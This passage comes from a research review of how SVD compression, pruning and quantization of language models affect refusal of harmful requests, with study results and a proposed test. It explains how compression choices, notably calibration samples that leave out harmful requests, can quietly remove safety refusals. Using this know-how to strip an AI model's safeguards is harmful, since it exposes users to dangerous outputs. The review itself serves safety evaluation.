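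Ŵ = UₖUₖᵀW

The compressed matrix keeps the part of W's output that lies in the k directions where its outputs on the sample are largest, and deletes the rest. SVD-LLM reaches the same optimum by rescaling W with the activations' covariance before decomposing it. ASVD approximates this optimum with less computation. Mingxue Xu describes it as multiplying each input coordinate's weights by a power of that coordinate's average absolute activation, typically the square root, then truncating the SVD and reversing the scaling.

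Like the curvature edit described earlier, activation-aware truncation can discard a rarely used direction even when its singular value is large. Suppose one direction has a gain of 3 but is active on only 0.1 percent of inputs, while another has a gain of 0.2 and is active on all of them. Both have activations of size 1 when active, and their outputs are perpendicular. Removing the first adds an average squared error of 3² × 0.001 = 0.009, and removing the second adds 0.2² × 1 = 0.04. Activation-aware truncation therefore removes the direction with a gain of 3, whereas plain truncation would remove the one with a gain of 0.2.

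Whether compression keeps the strong direction depends on the sample text. If the rare inputs made up 1 percent of the sample, the direction's score would be 0.09 and compression would keep it. The break-even share is about 0.44 percent. Samples are small, often a few hundred passages. If a behavior occurs in one passage in 1,000, a random sample of 256 passages has a 77 percent chance of missing it, and the direction's score is then zero.

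Rare behaviors have some protection because the method selects which output directions to keep. If harmful requests move the activation along a direction that ordinary text also often moves it along, the method keeps that direction. Refusal is most at risk when it depends on output directions that little else uses.

Wei and colleagues found safety-critical ranks with the same decomposition, using refusals of harmful requests as the sample. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the sample used to compress a model should therefore make the compressed model more likely to keep refusing.

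Tests on ordinary text suggest that the sample matters in practice. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOWRANKARENA*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 80 percent of its parameters with SVD-LLM, which normally draws its sample from the Wikipedia collection WikiText-2. Perplexity rose 2.4-fold on WikiText-2 (from 6.2 to 14.8) and 8.9-fold on C4, a collection of web pages (from 9.1 to 80.9). Harmful requests written in a chat format differ from Wikipedia much more than web pages do.

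Errors in earlier layers cause another mismatch. Many activation-aware methods use activations from the original model, but each compressed matrix will receive inputs that truncation has already altered. *AA-SVD* (2026) proposes a method that considers both the original and the altered inputs. This should reduce the accumulated error on text like the sample, but the method doesn't measure how the inputs will change for text outside the sample.

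### What evaluations of SVD compression measure

Shao and colleagues built LowRankArena because papers on SVD compression use different benchmarks and even define the amount of compression differently. They fix the budget with a keep ratio based on parameters:

keep ratio = sum of k(m + n) / sum of mn

Here m and n are the dimensions of each compressed matrix, k is its remaining rank, and the sums run over all the compressed matrices. At a keep ratio of 80 percent, a square matrix retains only 40 percent of its directions. The ratio applies only when the weights stay at their original precision, because some papers combine truncation with quantization and attribute the whole saving to low rank.

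Under these rules, no method was best in every case. At 80 percent, ASVD ranked second of five on Llama-1-7B but last on Llama-3.1-8B, where it averaged 35.3 percent on seven multiple-choice tests, slightly below the 35.7 percent expected from guessing. A finding about refusal in one compressed model may therefore be weak evidence about another, even when both have the same number of parameters.

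How severe the damage looks also depends on the measure. In the test where SVD-LLM raised C4 perplexity almost ninefold, the model's average multiple-choice score fell from 71.6 to 51.6 percent, still well above chance. Structured pruning, which removes whole components such as attention heads, did less damage than SVD when Shao and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B to 60 percent of its size. The pruning method LLM-Pruner gave a C4 perplexity of 34.9, compared with 51.8 for the best SVD method.

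Refusal is generated text, so a multiple-choice score is a weak check on it. *GA-SVD* (2026) finds that existing SVD methods damage generation and proposes a variant that recovers part of the loss in coding and math. Perplexity is not a sufficient check either, because two models with the same perplexity can differ in ability. Across Mingxue Xu's compressed models, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

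None of LowRankArena's task suites includes a refusal test. *UniComp* (2026) covers reliability in compressed models, but it compares pruning, quantization and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and leaves out low-rank compression.

### Refusal after pruning

Researchers have studied refusal more closely in models compressed by other means. Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. It resembles activation-aware truncation but works on individual weights, and both methods can remove parts of the model that matter only for rare inputs.

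Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, applied Wanda to LLaVA-1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. A judge model sorted its replies to harmful requests into three groups:

| Share of weights removed | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
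| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Compliance and refusals both fell between 30 and 50 percent pruning because the model gave incoherent answers more often. On a test that counted only harmful answers, the half-pruned model would therefore appear safer than the original.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible for refusal. They copied activations from harmless requests into the processing of harmful ones, one component at a time, and ranked the components by how much this changed the model's preference for words that open a refusal. After they pruned half the weights in the top 30 components, 32.5 percent of responses were coherent refusals, compared with an average of 32.6 percent after pruning random sets of 30.

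*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes pruning as deleting small weights that safety depends on while leaving accuracy intact. This is close to the tail hypothesis, applied to single weights instead of singular directions. The comparison by Elluru and colleagues neither supports nor refutes this description. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring half of the weights within each component, so a component can be essential to refusal and still work after pruning.

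In language models, removing whole layers has had larger effects. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that refusal of unsafe prompts fell in every model family tested, from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. Retraining restored refusal in a Qwen model only when the training data included safety examples. The model then refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts and 51 percent of harmless ones, as the original had. A different retraining plan, with no safety data, produced refusal rates of 50 percent on unsafe prompts and 6 percent on harmless ones. This supports the earlier concern that retraining on general text might restore ability without restoring refusal, although the second model was also much more useful on harmless requests.

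Pruning can strengthen refusal if the developer chooses which weights to remove for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights involved in producing harmful text, and refusals rose in models with safety training but fell in models without it. The amount of compression alone therefore doesn't predict whether refusals will rise or fall.

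### Refusal after quantization

Quantization provides the clearest cases of refusal falling while a quality score holds steady. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality fell by less than 2 points or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Formats with five or more bits changed refusal by less than 3 points, as measured by a judge model.

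This looks like version (c), with rounding in place of truncation. The measure of quality, BERTScore, is the weak part. It compares a model's text with a reference answer, and in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ it rose by 8.5 points while refusal fell by 68. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so BERTScore may have missed a loss of ability.

By contrast, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, changes in safety rose in proportion to the loss of reasoning ability, whether the quantization method was calibrated on ordinary text or worked math solutions. If this holds more widely, refusal is one of many abilities that decline together. The two studies used different models and different measures of both safety and ability, so quantization itself may not explain their disagreement.

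Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction before and after 4-bit quantization. The cosine similarity between the two stayed above 0.97 in every model, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A model can therefore stop refusing even though its refusal direction barely changes, perhaps because harmful requests no longer move its activations far enough along that direction. This is a reason for caution about the argument from the refusal vector, which predicts behavior from how much of that vector survives. The models that lost the most refusals also tended to begin their replies in more varied ways, which suggests that quantization had disrupted the repetitive openings that safety training produces.

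Averages can hide changes in other behaviors too. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that after 3-bit quantization, models gave stereotyped answers on 6 to 21 percent of the test items on which they had shown no bias, and ordinary quality measures did not detect the change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2 percent. Refusals could switch in the same way. If compression makes a model answer 20 dangerous requests it used to refuse and refuse 20 it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, but comparing replies prompt by prompt would reveal the changes.

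### The missing test on chat models

No published study appears to have compressed a safety-trained chat model with SVD and compared its loss of refusal with its loss of general ability at equal rank. Version (c) therefore remains untested for low-rank compression. Results from pruning and quantization make it plausible, but those methods introduce errors with a different structure than low-rank compression does.

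The structure of compression errors may affect safety behavior. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) tested models as agents following a written operating procedure and counted the steps they invented. At matched perplexity, low-rank errors made models invent steps, while pruning errors did not. The affected models had passed the usual checks on perplexity, accuracy and similarity to the original model.

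The paper attributes the failure to coherent errors, which point in the same direction and add up, whereas unrelated errors partly cancel. For example, if each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.1, the total is 3.2 when the errors share a direction but typically about 0.57 when their directions are unrelated. Low-rank compression could therefore shift a particular behavior more than pruning does, even when both change average predictions equally. This is the closest existing evidence that low-rank errors can damage a safety-relevant behavior without a matching rise in perplexity, although inventing steps is not the same as failing to refuse.

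A direct test could largely build on existing work. Shao and colleagues have released more than 3 terabytes of compressed models and their evaluation code, and their additional tests included instruction-tuned models. A researcher could add harmful and harmless requests to those evaluations and have a judge separate refusals from incoherent replies. To isolate the effect of the sample, the researcher could compress the same chat model twice to the same rank, once with ordinary text as the sample and once with some harmful requests and refusals mixed in. If only the second model kept refusing harmful requests at equal perplexity and accuracy, the first would have lost refusal because its sample omitted it, regardless of the size of the singular values involved.
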